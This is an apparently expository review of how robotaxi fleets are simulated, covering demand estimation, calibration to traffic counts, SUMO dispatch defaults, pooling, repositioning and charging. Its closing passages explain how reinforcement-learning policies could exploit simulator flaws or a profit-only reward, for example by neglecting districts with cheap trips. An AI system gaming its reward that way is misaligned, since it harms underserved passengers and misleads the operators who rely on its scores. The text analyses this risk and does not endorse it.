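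Letting simulated travellers choose how to travel helps only if the model includes the right alternatives. *Dynamic Pricing in Shared Mobility on Demand Service* (2018) derives its demand from recorded trajectories and lets travellers respond to fares, but they can choose only between driving and taking a taxi. The paper leaves out public transport, walking and cycling to keep the model simple, so the simulated taxis cannot draw passengers away from buses.

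### Trip tables from mobile phones

An origin-destination table gives the number of trips between each pair of districts at each time of day. It can cover all travellers, and mobile phone data offer a cheap way to estimate it. Alazzawi, Hummel and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the Impact of Shared, Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Mobility*, estimated a table for Milan from records of internet use in grid squares 235 metres wide. They assumed that internet use rises and falls with the number of people in a square, and used traffic counts to convert the relative figures into numbers of vehicles.

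Such data show where people are but not which trips they made. If 500 people move from one square to another while 500 go the other way, the totals stay the same. The Milan team drew starting points from one density map and destinations from another, and randomTrips paired them. The data also don't show what share of travellers would switch to a taxi, so the team set that share and varied it.

### Synthetic populations

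A synthetic population is a set of artificial residents whose ages, jobs, homes and daily schedules match the statistics of a real region. Hörl, Balać and Axhausen (2019), in *Dynamic demand estimation for an AMoD system in Paris*, built one for Paris and its surroundings. (AMoD, or autonomous mobility on demand, is another name for a robotaxi service.)

The researchers began with households from a large sample of the 2015 census and scaled the sample up to the full population. They gave each artificial resident the daily schedule of a similar person from a travel survey of 35,175 people. The census records only each household's zone, so they placed each home at random within its zone. They drew workplaces and schools from tables of commuter flows, and shops and leisure destinations from a register of businesses, choosing places that fitted the travel times in the schedule.

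Much of this is still random, but the random choices are based on far more data than in randomTrips. For example, a resident who drives to work in the morning also has to get the car home. The weak point is the survey, in which each respondent represents about 340 of the region's roughly 12 million residents. Unusual trips may therefore be missing or too frequent.

The simulated population includes people who never take taxis, along with the trips they make now. To predict which of them would switch, the modeller needs a theory of how people choose. The simplest approach is to assume that everyone making a certain kind of trip would switch. In a study of Berlin that Hörl and colleagues summarise, taxis replaced all car trips within the city, and one taxi could replace ten cars. Because the study assumed that every driver would switch, its result is an estimate of capacity.

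### Fitting background traffic to road counts

Cities count cars with cameras and with induction loops, which are wires under the road that detect passing vehicles. SUMO's routeSampler uses these counts to generate background traffic. The modeller supplies a large set of possible routes, and the program picks routes from it until the number of cars on each measured street matches the count.

Other methods don't need a set of routes. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization*, the source of the Brussels simulation described above, divides the city into regions and adjusts the number of cars that start in each until simulated traffic is close to the counts.

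A common measure of fit is the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the number of vehicles per hour in the model and C is the number counted on the road. If the model has 1,100 and the counter recorded 1,000, GEH is √(20,000 / 2,100), or about 3.1. By custom, a value below 5 is acceptable.

The formula allows larger percentage errors on quiet streets. A model with 150 cars an hour against a count of 100 is 50% too high but scores 4.5 and passes. The score also depends on the units. A 10% error scores 3.1 on an hourly count (1,100 vehicles against 1,000) but 9.8 on a daily count of 10,000. *13.5.2.3 Throughput*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends a value of 3 or lower and accepts 3 to 5 on local roads. But it applies the formula to vehicles per lane, which makes the test easier to pass. If the 1,100 and 1,000 vehicles are spread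 over two lanes, the figures become 550 and 500, and GEH falls to 2.2.

According to the forum post *information on GEH/Routesampler* (2024), routeSampler outputs the percentage of counts with a GEH below 5. A good score at this stage means only that the chosen routes add up to the right totals before the simulation runs. During the simulation, cars may get stuck in jams and never reach the counters.

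This happened in a second model of Mannheim. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Calibrating SUMO Scenarios With Evolutionary Algorithms*, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025) simulated 11 square kilometres of the city with data from eight induction loop sites and 13 cameras. They compared several sets of routes for routeSampler by measuring how far the simulated loop counts were from the real ones. The second error measure below, the normalised root mean square error (NRMSE), gives extra weight to large errors.

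| Routes given to routeSampler | Period | Relative error | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 hours | 83% | 0.89 |
| From GPS records | 3 hours | 40% | 0.52 |
| From GPS records, weighted by how often drivers used them | 3 hours | 19% | 0.27 |
| GPS routes with optimised weights | 3 hours | 4% | 0.08 |
| GPS routes with optimised weights | 24 hours | 14% | 0.23 |
| The same, with rerouting and other changes | 24 hours | 7% | 0.13 |

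With random routes, less than 20% of the intended traffic got through. To optimise the weights, the researchers' program simulated the morning with 120 sets of weights, used the best quarter to generate 120 new sets, and repeated this for 100 rounds. The 12,000 simulations took about 15 hours with 60 running at once.

The last row combines three changes. A fifth of the cars could reroute during the trip, the time step fell to a quarter of a second, and SUMO discarded any car that couldn't enter the network within 100 seconds. The third change relieves congestion by removing traffic, so the lower error may not come entirely from more realistic driving. Teleports were fairly rare, with 39 among 41,793 vehicles (0.09%) in the three-hour version and 609 among 225,947 (0.27%) in the 24-hour version. The 24-hour rate is within the looser of the two limits that SUMO's developers have suggested but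 exceeds the stricter one.

An error of 4% is very low for a city model, but Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt judged the result using the same loops that had supplied the counts for routeSampler. The figure therefore measures calibration, the adjustment of a model to observed data. Validation would require data they had not used, such as counts from other streets or another day. They fitted the model to a single date, 16 May 2023, and write that they have not examined how well it works for other dates.

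Their review of public SUMO scenarios gives some idea of how large errors normally are. A model of Ingolstadt by Harth, Langer and Bogenberger (2022), which used traffic counts and signal-phase records, had relative errors of 13% to 18%. Another model of the same city, InTAS, had an NRMSE of 0.33. The models of Luxembourg and Monaco derive their traffic from public statistics, and the papers that introduced them don't report how well it matches real traffic. A researcher can download any of these cities and add taxis, but results for Luxembourg or Monaco would depend on simulated traffic for which nobody has published a comparison with measurements.

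### Different trips with the same counts

Even a perfect fit to traffic counts does not determine where each car is going. Suppose residents of two districts, A and B, cross the same bridge to reach offices at C and shops at D. Counters record 500 cars leaving each district, 1,000 on the bridge, and 500 arriving at each destination. All three trip tables below match every count.

| Trip | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
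|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| A to D | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| B to C | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| B to D | 500 | 0 | 250 |

The choice of table can change the outcome of a taxi experiment. Suppose there is also a slow back road from A to D, and taxis that stop near the bridge cause a queue. The same taxis cause more delay with Table 1, where no drivers can switch to the back road, than with Table 2, where 500 can.

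The problem is much larger in a real city. A map with 100 districts has 9,900 pairs of origin and destination, and few cities have that many counters. Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt had to set weights for 6,617 routes using only 15 numbers per hour from loops, plus camera counts of turning cars. They started from the frequencies in the GPS data, which keeps the result closer to real driving, although the data come from one provider's vehicles. They write that the resulting traffic is only one possibility and "may or may not resemble the actual traffic flows".

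Traffic counts also include the taxis that already operate in a city. If a modeller fits background traffic to the counts and then adds robotaxis to serve recorded taxi trips, the simulation includes those trips twice. The same happens when robotaxi passengers used to drive, unless the modeller removes their cars from the background. Those cars are hard to identify in traffic from routeSampler, because it doesn't link cars to particular people.

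### Fixed and responsive demand

With fixed demand, the list of requests stays the same however long passengers wait and whatever they pay. Boesch, Ciari and Axhausen (2016) simulated greater Zurich this way, combining several preset levels of demand with several fleet sizes. In *Semi-on-Demand Off-Peak Transit Services with Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, Ng, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) also assume that total demand on ten Munich bus routes does not respond to the service, because they want to find the best way to run the service.

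Fixed demand is a poor basis for predicting how much traffic a service will cause. *Shared Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Service Design* (2019) notes that many simulations of driverless fleets leave out either travelers' choice of transport or the effect of congestion on travel times.

Models with responsive demand usually give each option a score, called its utility, that falls with time and cost. The logit formula turns the scores into probabilities:

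P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

P(i) is the probability that a traveller chooses option i, u_i is the utility of that option, and the sum covers all available options. The option with the highest utility is the most likely choice, but travellers sometimes choose another for reasons the modeller can't observe.

In the Paris model, utility falls by 0.017 for each minute in a taxi or on public transport, 0.0484 for each minute waiting for a taxi, 0.0804 for each minute walking to or from a stop, and 0.206 for each euro of taxi fare. Someone without a car who has a season ticket pays nothing extra for a bus ride. If the trip takes 15 minutes on the bus and 10 minutes of walking, its utility is −(15 × 0.017 + 10 × 0.0804) = −1.06. A taxi would take 12 minutes to drive the 5 kilometres.

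| Taxi fare per km | Wait | Utility of the taxi | Probability of taking the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.27 | 4 minutes | −0.68 | 59% |
| €0.27 | 10 minutes | −0.97 | 52% |
| €1.07 | 4 minutes | −1.50 | 39% |

The highest fare was the minimum for a Paris taxi at the time of the study, and the simulation produced the €0.27 fare. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the values used to calculate them. Hörl and colleagues had no survey of Parisians' attitudes to driverless taxis, so they used the values for public transport and adjusted a model from Zurich until it reproduced how people in the Paris region travel now. In effect, they assumed that people like sitting in a driverless taxi as much as sitting on a train.

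The logit formula also has the known weakness of ignoring how similar the options are. If a traveller is equally likely to drive or take the bus, the formula predicts that a new taxi service will take the same number of trips from each, even if the service is much more like one than the other. This is a serious limitation for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will take most of its bus passengers. Differences between the simulated people reduce the problem, since many of them have no car and so can't choose to drive.

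### From fleet size to demand and back

Waiting time depends on how many taxis are idle, which in turn depends on demand. In the example above, 59% of such travellers choose the taxi if they expect to wait four minutes. If the fleet is too small for that many passengers, the wait may grow to ten minutes. The share choosing the taxi then drops towards 52%, which shortens the wait again. The modeller repeats the simulated day until the wait travellers expect matches the wait they get.

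The number of requests a fleet can serve is not proportional to its size. Karamanis, Cheong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Critical Fleet Sizes Using a Novel Agent-Based Modelling Framework* that a smaller fleet also makes the drive to each pickup longer. When few taxis are idle, the nearest one is farther away and takes longer to complete each job, which leaves even fewer idle. Below a critical fleet size, requests arrive faster than the taxis can serve them. The queue then keeps growing if the simulation holds demand fixed, but if demand responds to waiting times, people give up and take the bus.

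Passenger demand depends on waiting times and fares, and both change with fleet size. A larger fleet shortens waits but costs more, and the operator has to recover the cost from passengers. In the Paris simulation, the fare falls as the fleet grows to about 10,000 taxis and rises after that. Demand peaks at about 25,000 taxis, with 1.2 million trips a day at €0.27 per kilometre. When Hörl and colleagues converted every trip that a taxi could serve into a taxi trip, the total was 2.3 million a day. A planner who assumed fixed demand would therefore have sized the fleet for almost twice as many trips.

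### The Zurich study

The Paris work adapted a method from Zurich, where the researchers had better data. *Simulation of price, customer behaviour and system impact* (Hörl, Becker and Axhausen, 2021) presents the full Zurich study, which combines a cost model for driverless fleets, a survey and a MATSim simulation of the city. The cost model includes fuel, maintenance, dispatching and cleaning, as described in *An integrated simulation environment for Autonomous Mobility on Demand in Zurich* (Hörl, 2018). In the survey, 343 people considered trips with and without a driverless taxi among the options. The researchers ran the three parts in turn, with fares that just covered the operator's costs, until costs, waiting times and demand stopped changing.

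Demand was highest with 4,000 taxis, which attracted about 150,000 requests a day, or 38 per taxi. Passengers waited about 4 minutes on average and paid 0.75 Swiss francs per kilometre. Smaller fleets lost passengers because of longer waits, and larger ones because of higher fares. EE World's *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities*, a report on an earlier version of the work, put the best fleet size at 3,000, so the optimum is sensitive to the details of the model.

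The total distance driven in the city rose by up to 100%, which the study attributes to people who switched from other means of transport. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *Automated taxis expected to increase vehicles miles traveled* (2020), adds that the taxis drew people away from public transport, walking and cycling, while car ownership fell by only about 5 percentage points.

The doubling is uncertain because the survey respondents were judging a service that none of them could use at the time. An increase of some size is more credible, because in a city where many people use public transport, a cheap door-to-door taxi will attract some of them, and each one adds traffic if rides aren't pooled. The result applies to an unregulated service that carries one passenger at a time, and the researchers discuss regulation as a remedy.

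The Paris study also found that many taxi passengers had switched from public transport, but it leaves out several other effects. The simulation doesn't allow people who walk or cycle today to switch to taxis. It also keeps street travel times as they were before the taxis arrived, so extra traffic doesn't slow anyone down.

Balać and colleagues note that driverless taxis would give people who cannot drive access to car travel, which could add to traffic. The Paris model also leaves out these new trips. Its schedules come from a survey of current behaviour, so people can change how they travel but not how often. Someone who stays at home because there is no evening bus will still stay at home in the simulation when a taxi is available. To include such trips, a modeller would have to guess how many there are, for example by adding evening outings to the schedules of people without a driving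 licence.

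## How the simulated fleet is dispatched, repositioned and charged

A simulation with streets, background traffic and ride requests still needs a dispatcher, a program that tells each taxi where to go. SUMO includes a basic one, and researchers have written more capable ones, some of which connect to SUMO. The choice of dispatcher affects waiting times, and therefore how many taxis a city seems to need.

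### SUMO's taxi device

In SUMO, a modeller adds a vehicle to a taxi fleet by attaching a taxi device, which is an optional component. The modeller gives simulated people taxi rides from one road segment (edge) to another, and SUMO creates a reservation for each ride. By default, it calls the dispatcher every 60 seconds to match open reservations with taxis. SUMO then finds a route for each matched taxi and adds stops for the pickup and drop-off.

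The SUMO's *Taxi* guide lists four states that a taxi can be in:

| Code | State | What the taxi is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | Idle, with no assigned passenger |
| 1 | Pickup | Driving to a passenger |
| 2 | Occupied | Driving a passenger to the drop-off point |
| 3 | Pickup and occupied | Carrying a passenger, with another still to collect |

By default, a taxi leaves the pickup point as soon as its passenger is on board. At the destination, it waits for 60 seconds and then returns to state 0.

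An ordinary vehicle disappears at the end of its route, so an idle taxi needs a rule to keep it in the simulation. By default, it parks off the road at its last drop-off point. The modeller can instead make it drive to random streets until the next request, or send it to a taxi stand.

For each taxi, SUMO records the number of passengers and the distance and time driven with someone on board. The modeller has to use the taxi's total distance to work out the share driven empty. The guide's sample record shows five passengers and 6.75 occupied kilometres. If that taxi had driven 10 kilometres in total, it would have driven 32.5% of them empty.

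### Greedy dispatch and the assignment problem

SUMO's simplest dispatch rule, greedy, goes through the reservations in order of time and gives each one the idle taxi that can get there fastest. Another rule, greedyClosest, instead repeatedly matches the taxi and passenger with the shortest pickup time among all remaining pairs, according to the source code in *MSDispatch_Greedy.cpp*.

Both rules can produce poor results even with two taxis and two customers. The table gives the pickup times in minutes.

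| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi A | 2 | 3 |
| Taxi B | 3 | 10 |

If customer 1 booked first, greedy sends taxi A to customer 1. Only taxi B is left for customer 2, so the pickup times add up to 12 minutes. The greedyClosest rule also starts with taxi A and customer 1, because 2 minutes is the shortest time in the table, so its total is also 12 minutes. Sending taxi B to customer 1 and taxi A to customer 2 takes 6 minutes in total. Customer 1 waits one minute longer, and customer 2 waits seven minutes less. If customer 2 had booked first, greedy would have produced this assignment by chance.

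Finding the best combination is known as the assignment problem. If there are at least as many idle taxis as customers, it reads:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · x_ij

subject to:

- Σ_j x_ij ≤ 1 for every taxi i
- Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every customer j
- x_ij is 0 or 1

Here c_ij is the time taxi i needs to reach customer j, and x_ij is 1 if the dispatcher sends that taxi to that customer. The first condition limits each taxi to at most one customer, and the second gives each customer exactly one taxi. When customers outnumber taxis, the conditions swap, so every taxi gets a customer but some customers have to wait. Ten taxis and ten customers can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best pairing without trying them all.

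During a shortage, minimizing the total c_ij could leave a customer in a remote suburb unassigned round after round because other customers are always closer to a taxi. Greedy dispatch avoids this by serving the earliest reservation first. A dispatcher that solves the assignment problem can get a similar effect by lowering c_ij for customers who have already waited a long time.

When idle taxis are plentiful, most customers have one nearby and the dispatch rules give similar results. The differences grow when taxis are scarce, as they are when a planner tests how small the fleet can be. A study that uses greedy dispatch may therefore conclude that a city needs more taxis than it would need with a better dispatcher.

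The greedy rules also assign only empty taxis, so they may send a car from eight minutes away while another is about to drop off a passenger nearby. An optional setting partly corrects this by letting a taxi that has just become idle take over a pickup from one farther away. The rules drop a reservation only if no taxi can reach the pickup or drop-off point. Everyone else waits as long as it takes, so average waits can reach several hours when the fleet is small.

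To use a better rule, the modeller dispatches the taxis from an outside program through TraCI. The program gets the open reservations and idle taxis from SUMO, matches them, and sends each taxi a list of reservations. Each reservation appears in the list twice, first for the pickup and then for the drop-off. The list [a, b, a, b] means that the taxi picks up passengers a and b, drops off a, and then drops off b. SUMO still handles the route and the stops. SUMO's taxi tutorial shows the whole exchange in four lines of Python, which send the first taxi in the list to the first reservation. A realistic dispatcher would solve the assignment problem instead.

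### Default settings that change the results

Several of the taxi device's default settings can shift waiting times or congestion.

| Setting | Default | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Time between dispatcher calls | 60 seconds | Longer waits than with immediate dispatch |
| Duration of a pickup | 0 seconds | Shorter waits, because taxis become free sooner |
| Duration of a drop-off | 60 seconds | Longer waits, if real passengers get out faster |
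| Where taxis stop | Off the driving lane | Less congestion |
| What idle taxis do | Park off the road where they are | Less congestion and empty driving, but possibly longer waits |

If requests arrive evenly, the 60-second interval adds an average of 30 seconds before the dispatcher considers a request, which is an eighth of a four-minute wait. Collecting requests can be worth the delay if the dispatcher then finds the best joint assignment, as in the example with two taxis, but the greedy rule does not search for one.

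By default, a taxi in SUMO stands still for 60 seconds per ride, all of it at the destination. The Manhattan example in FleetPy has the same total but allows 30 seconds for getting in and 30 for getting out. With SUMO's defaults, the simulation would show almost no taxis standing outside a railway station, even if hundreds of people got into taxis there.

By default, simulated taxis stop off the lane, as if every address had a free space. This is probably the most important default in a study of congestion, because on a one-lane street with 600 cars an hour, ten cars arrive behind a taxi that blocks the lane for a minute. The modeller can make taxis stop in the lane instead, but then they block traffic even where the real street has a loading bay. Running the simulation both ways gives a range for the delay.

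Idle taxis also need space. At 7.5 metres per car, 500 parked taxis would fill 3.75 kilometres of kerb, which is available to them by default in SUMO. Under the random-driving rule, they would add to traffic the whole time they were idle.

A larger fleet usually makes more stops and has more idle cars, so these defaults hide more of its effect on traffic.

When SUMO chooses a traveller's means of transport by comparing travel times, it adds a default 300 seconds to a taxi trip for waiting and getting in. This figure is the same whether the fleet has 50 taxis or 5,000, so unless the modeller adjusts it, a shortage of taxis doesn't discourage anyone from choosing one.

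### Pooling passengers

With pooling, the dispatcher also has to decide who travels together and in what order the taxi makes its stops. A possible trip T consists of one or more requests and an order of stops. It is acceptable for a taxi if the car has enough seats and every passenger r on the trip meets two limits:

- wait_r ≤ W
- ride_r ≤ α · direct_r + β

W is the longest acceptable wait, and direct_r is the travel time without a detour. With α = 1.2 and β = 0, a 20-minute ride may take up to 24 minutes. The dispatcher then chooses among the acceptable trips:

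minimise Σ_v Σ_T c_vT · y_vT + p · Σ_r z_r

subject to:

- Σ_T y_vT ≤ 1 for every taxi v
- Σ_v Σ_(T containing r) y_vT + z_r = 1 for every request r
- y_vT and z_r are 0 or 1

Assigning taxi v to trip T adds c_vT to the total that the dispatcher minimizes, and y_vT is 1 if the dispatcher makes that assignment. If it rejects request r, z_r is 1 and the total rises by a penalty p. When every trip contains a single request and the dispatcher rejects none, this is the assignment problem again.

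The number of possible trips grows quickly with the number of open requests. A hundred requests can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, each with several possible orders of stops. The limits on waits and detours keep the problem manageable by ruling out most groups early.

SUMO's greedyShared rule combines at most two passengers' trips. It assigns a taxi to the first passenger as greedy does, then searches for a second to collect on the way. In SUMO's *MSDispatch_GreedyShared.cpp*, the rule calculates the extra time for both orders of drop-off. By default, each passenger's detour must be shorter than 300 seconds and less than 20% of their direct travel time. A three-minute detour is acceptable on a 20-minute ride, where it adds 15%, but not on a 10-minute ride, where it adds 30%. The 300-second limit matters only for rides longer than 25 minutes.

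This rule probably finds fewer shared rides than a real operator would. It pairs only passengers whose reservations are open at the same dispatcher call, so someone who books two minutes later can't join. It also accepts the first suitable partner instead of searching for the best one. The detour limits don't count the second passenger's wait, so it may be long if the pickup point is near the end of the first passenger's route.

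A fourth rule, routeExtension, can combine more than two passengers. Jakob Erdmann explains in *A question about routeExtension algorithm in taxi service* (2025) that it first assigns a free taxi to the customer who has waited longest, then adds others whose routes overlap, up to the number of seats. It doesn't optimise any overall objective. Erdmann recommends it for networks shaped like a corridor and notes that adding a stop at the start of the route may delay the first customer.

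SUMO also comes with two pooling programs, drtOnline and drtOrtools, that work through TraCI. According to SUMO's *drtOnline.py* guide, both collect requests for 30 seconds and allow waits of up to 15 minutes by default. drtOnline lets a ride take up to twice its direct travel time, so a 15-minute ride may take 30 minutes, while greedyShared would allow less than 18. drtOrtools limits a passenger's route to 1.5 times the shortest possible one, measured by distance unless the modeller chooses time. Two studies of "pooled taxis in SUMO" may therefore describe very different services.

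In *Simulation of Demand Responsive Transport using a dynamic scheduling tool with SUMO*, Armellini (2022) tested the scheduling program drtOnline in a simulation of two central districts of Brunswick, Germany. The program first finds all pairs of requests that could share a vehicle, builds longer trips from them, and then picks the best set of trips. It can also reroute vehicles that are already driving. The simulation included 50 six-seat vehicles, 956 requests between 6 and 10 a.m., and background traffic.

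Over five runs, the fleet turned down between 72 and 121 requests. Passengers waited 7.8 minutes on average, and their journeys took 1.28 times as long as by private car. No vehicle carried more than four people. In the first run, the fleet drove 2,758 kilometres despite pooling, 80% more than the 1,534 kilometres private cars would have driven on the passengers' direct routes. One reason is probably that few passengers could share rides with only 956 requests over four hours. Each run took about 95 minutes to simulate five hours, and Armellini writes that the method is unsuitable for a whole city.

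### Dispatching millions of requests

A simpler method makes pooling possible on a much larger scale. When a request arrives, the dispatcher leaves existing assignments in place and looks for the cheapest point in any vehicle's schedule to insert the new pickup and drop-off. Mt-KaRRi, a program from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, works this way. In Laupichler, Andre and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation*, the cost of an insertion for door-to-door rides, with the default weights, is:

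cost = new passenger's trip time + delay to other passengers + extra time the vehicle is in use

Suppose an idle taxi could collect a passenger in 4 minutes and drive to the destination in 12. The passenger's trip would take 16 minutes and occupy the taxi for 16 minutes, for a total of 32. With a taxi that already has a rider, the same passenger's trip might take 20 minutes, delay the other rider by 3 and keep the taxi in use for 5 minutes longer, for a total of 28. The second total is lower, so the two passengers share.

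The program also limits how much a later insertion can delay passengers who have already accepted a ride. Their pickup may be at most 10 minutes later, and their trip may grow to at most 1.4 times the accepted time plus 10 minutes. The limit on trip time is loose, since a trip offered as 20 minutes could take 38.

The slowest step is calculating how long each vehicle would take to reach a new passenger. Mt-KaRRi adds shortcuts to its road map in advance so searches can skip most minor streets. It also ignores vehicles that couldn't make the detour without breaking a promise to someone on board. It collects requests for five seconds and processes them in parallel. If several requests need the same vehicle, one passenger gets it and the program searches again for the others.

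The largest test used 500,000 vehicles and covered all 25.4 million trips between midnight and 9 a.m. in a simulated Los Angeles region. On a computer with 96 processor cores, Mt-KaRRi needed 1.84 milliseconds per request, compared with about 68 milliseconds for the version that handles requests one at a time. At these rates, the whole test takes about 13 hours instead of 20 days. With 50,000 vehicles, the time per request fell to 0.35 milliseconds.

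Laupichler and colleagues also tested how collecting requests for longer before searching affects the service. Waiting times rose more than any other measure, because a passenger may wait for the whole interval before the search starts. They chose a five-second interval because longer ones made the program only slightly faster on large problems. This suggests that SUMO's 60-second default is long for a modern dispatcher.

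Whether pooling reduces driving time also depends on scale. When few people in Los Angeles considered using the service, its vehicles spent more time on the road than private cars would have, as in Brunswick. With many customers and a large fleet, they spent up to 36% less. But fuller vehicles also meant longer rides. With 125,000 vehicles and the most customers, moving vehicles carried an average of 2.32 people, whose time on board was 68% longer than a direct car trip.

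Asking passengers to walk a short distance reduces the conflict. In a test in Karlsruhe with 50,000 vehicles, passengers walked an average of 53 seconds to the pickup point and 12 seconds from the drop-off point. Waits fell from 5 minutes 46 seconds to 4 minutes, and the fleet's total driving time fell by 9.5%.

Mt-KaRRi uses fixed travel times, so even hundreds of thousands of simulated vehicles don't slow one another down. The Los Angeles results therefore show how well trips can be combined, but not how traffic would flow. The method could handle changing travel times, though the program would also have to reroute vehicles and perhaps reassign their passengers.

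### Repositioning idle taxis

Demand is rarely balanced in both directions. Suppose that in the morning 100 people an hour take a taxi from a suburb to the centre, and 40 go the other way. Every hour, 60 taxis have to return to the suburb empty. If every trip is 5 kilometres long, the fleet drives 700 kilometres an hour with passengers and 300 without, so its empty distance share is 30%, even if every passenger is right next to a taxi at pickup.

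The operator can't avoid this driving without turning passengers away, but it can choose when to send the taxis. If they wait in the centre until someone in the suburb books, that passenger waits for the whole drive. Sending them earlier shortens the wait, but the operator has to forecast where people will book, and some taxis will go to places where nobody does.

In *Putting Ridesharing to the Test*, Danassis, Sakota and colleagues compared 12 algorithms for pooling and dispatch using New York taxi records. They also tested repositioning methods that predict requests from past data and match idle taxis to them as if they were real bookings. Several measures of service quality improved by around 50% in the best cases. But the simulated taxis always drove at 22 km/h, so repositioning couldn't add to congestion in the simulation.

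More advanced methods plan several steps ahead. In model predictive control, the program forecasts demand, plans the coming period, carries out only the first step, and repeats the process with new data. Jacobsen, Kulcsár and Lindman (2025), in *Combined Stochastic and Robust Optimization for Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand*, use a neural network to generate many possible futures and look for a plan that works well across them. In simulations of San Francisco and Chicago, their method cut median waits by up to 36% and repositioning distance by 27% compared with simpler controllers, so shorter waits don't always require more empty driving.

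SUMO has no forecast-based repositioning rule, but a TraCI program can move an idle taxi by extending its route, ending its current stop, and adding a new stop at the destination. A simulation of San Francisco, discussed later, examines where taxis should wait between rides. Operators also compare dispatch policies in live trials.

### Deciding when to charge

Robotaxis are usually electric, so a car that is free to reposition may also need to charge. None of SUMO's built-in dispatch rules checks the battery. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that about six hours of continuous city driving drains an electric Jaguar's battery, and that charging it to 80% takes around an hour. With only one or two depots, driving to one also takes time.

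Their paper uses a fluid model, which describes how many vehicles per hour move between places and battery levels instead of tracking individual cars. The model chooses these flows to earn the most profit from fares after repositioning costs. The main constraint is the size of the fleet:

Σ (vehicles per hour starting an activity × hours the activity takes) ≤ number of vehicles

If 1,000 cars an hour go to the depot and each stays for an hour, 1,000 cars are always out of service there.

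In the best solution, each part of the city has its own battery threshold. Cars above the threshold never go to the depot, and cars below it never reposition to another district. The threshold is higher close to the depot, where an early visit takes little time, and lower where demand is strong. A car near the depot with 40% charge may therefore benefit from charging before a trip takes it far away.

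The best destination for an empty car also depends on its battery. Afèche and colleagues define a district's battery sensitivity as the value of one more battery level to a car there:

Δ_ik = π_ik − π_i,k−1

The value of having a car in district i with battery level k is π_ik. An extra battery level is worth more far from the depot because it postpones a long drive back. The model therefore sends cars with low batteries to districts near the depot and well-charged cars to busy districts farther away.

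The researchers applied the model to Manhattan, using 2025 trip records for companies such as Uber and Lyft. They divided the borough into 64 zones and assumed a fleet of 7,000 cars with one depot in Queens. Cars operated between 80% and 20% charge, which was enough for six hours of driving, and each depot visit took an hour. About 1,000 cars were at the depot at any time during peak hours.

| | Monday, 3 to 9 p.m. | Monday, midnight to 6 a.m. |
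|---|---|---|
| Gain in profit from taking the battery into account | At least 10.5% | At least 30.1% |
| Gain per hour | About $13,000 | About $6,100 |

Two simple rules together achieved 82.9% of the full solution's gain. One sends some cars to charge early, and the other keeps cars with low batteries away from battery-sensitive districts. The second rule alone achieved 79.1% of the gain.

A real operator would probably gain less than the table suggests. The comparison policy sends cars to the depot only when their charge falls to 20%, and it repositions them regardless of charge. A company that has run electric taxis for years is unlikely to manage charging so poorly. The benefit also shrinks with more depots, although it stayed above 2.5% with six.

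The model also has no traffic, so travel times don't depend on what the fleet does. Demand is steady within each six-hour period, and the recorded trips leave out unmet demand. A modeller could test the thresholds in SUMO, where a car might get stuck in traffic on the way to the depot and arrive with less charge than planned.

### Training a control policy in a simulator

Researchers can let a program learn rules by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, instead of writing them by hand. The program controls a simulated fleet for many days and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its score. The resulting decision rule, usually a neural network, is called a policy.

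OpenHail, released in September 2026, is a simulator built for this purpose. *OpenHail* (Schettini, Kullman and Mendoza, 2026) defines what the policy receives and what it controls.

| Part | Content in OpenHail |
|---|---|
| Observation | Open requests; each taxi's location, battery and current job; queues at the chargers; the time |
| Action | Which taxi serves which request; whether each taxi should move, and whether it should charge there; when to decide next |
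| Reward | Fares minus the costs of driving and charging since the last decision |

The policy can't see future requests. It has to learn that an empty drive, which costs money now, may bring in a fare later. Reinforcement learning usually handles this by adding up rewards over time, with later ones counting slightly less:

G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

If a repositioning drive costs $2 and leads to a $12 fare two decisions later, its value with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 is −2 + 0.99² × 12, or about $9.76. Staying put might earn nothing. After each batch of simulated driving, the learning algorithm makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. OpenHail's experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change at once so that a few lucky fares don't distort it.

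The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 16 combinations of fleet size and number of waiting locations, using 500 simulated days per policy. Training took from about half an hour for 100 taxis to 21 hours for 2,000. The policies controlled only repositioning and charging, with new decisions every 15 minutes. A fixed rule assigned the nearest suitable taxi to each request.

Once trained, the policy for the largest fleet took 78 seconds to control a simulated day, compared with 38 for a simple rule based on distance. The paper's speed measurements show that training for a fleet of 2,000 is practical on an ordinary processor, but the paper does not report whether the trained policies earn more than the simple rule.

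Training can also teach a policy behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, a risk that hand-written rules mostly avoid. In OpenHail, for example, cars drive at a constant speed and there is no congestion. Suppose a policy learns to send 300 taxis to a stadium just before a concert ends. In the simulator they all arrive on time, so training does nothing to discourage this. On a real road, if the last junction lets one car through every four seconds, the final taxi would arrive 20 minutes after the first.

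More detailed simulators also have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. With SUMO's default settings, a policy might learn to leave idle taxis on the busiest street in the city, because parking there is free and never blocks a lane. It might also learn to send taxis into jams if SUMO regularly teleports them out. Training reinforces whatever actions earned a high score, including those that exploit the simulator's errors.

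OpenHail's reward counts fares and costs but has no separate penalty for leaving a passenger behind. A policy that also controlled assignments could therefore raise profit by neglecting districts with short, cheap trips. Even a perfect simulator would not fix this, because the problem would come from the chosen goal.

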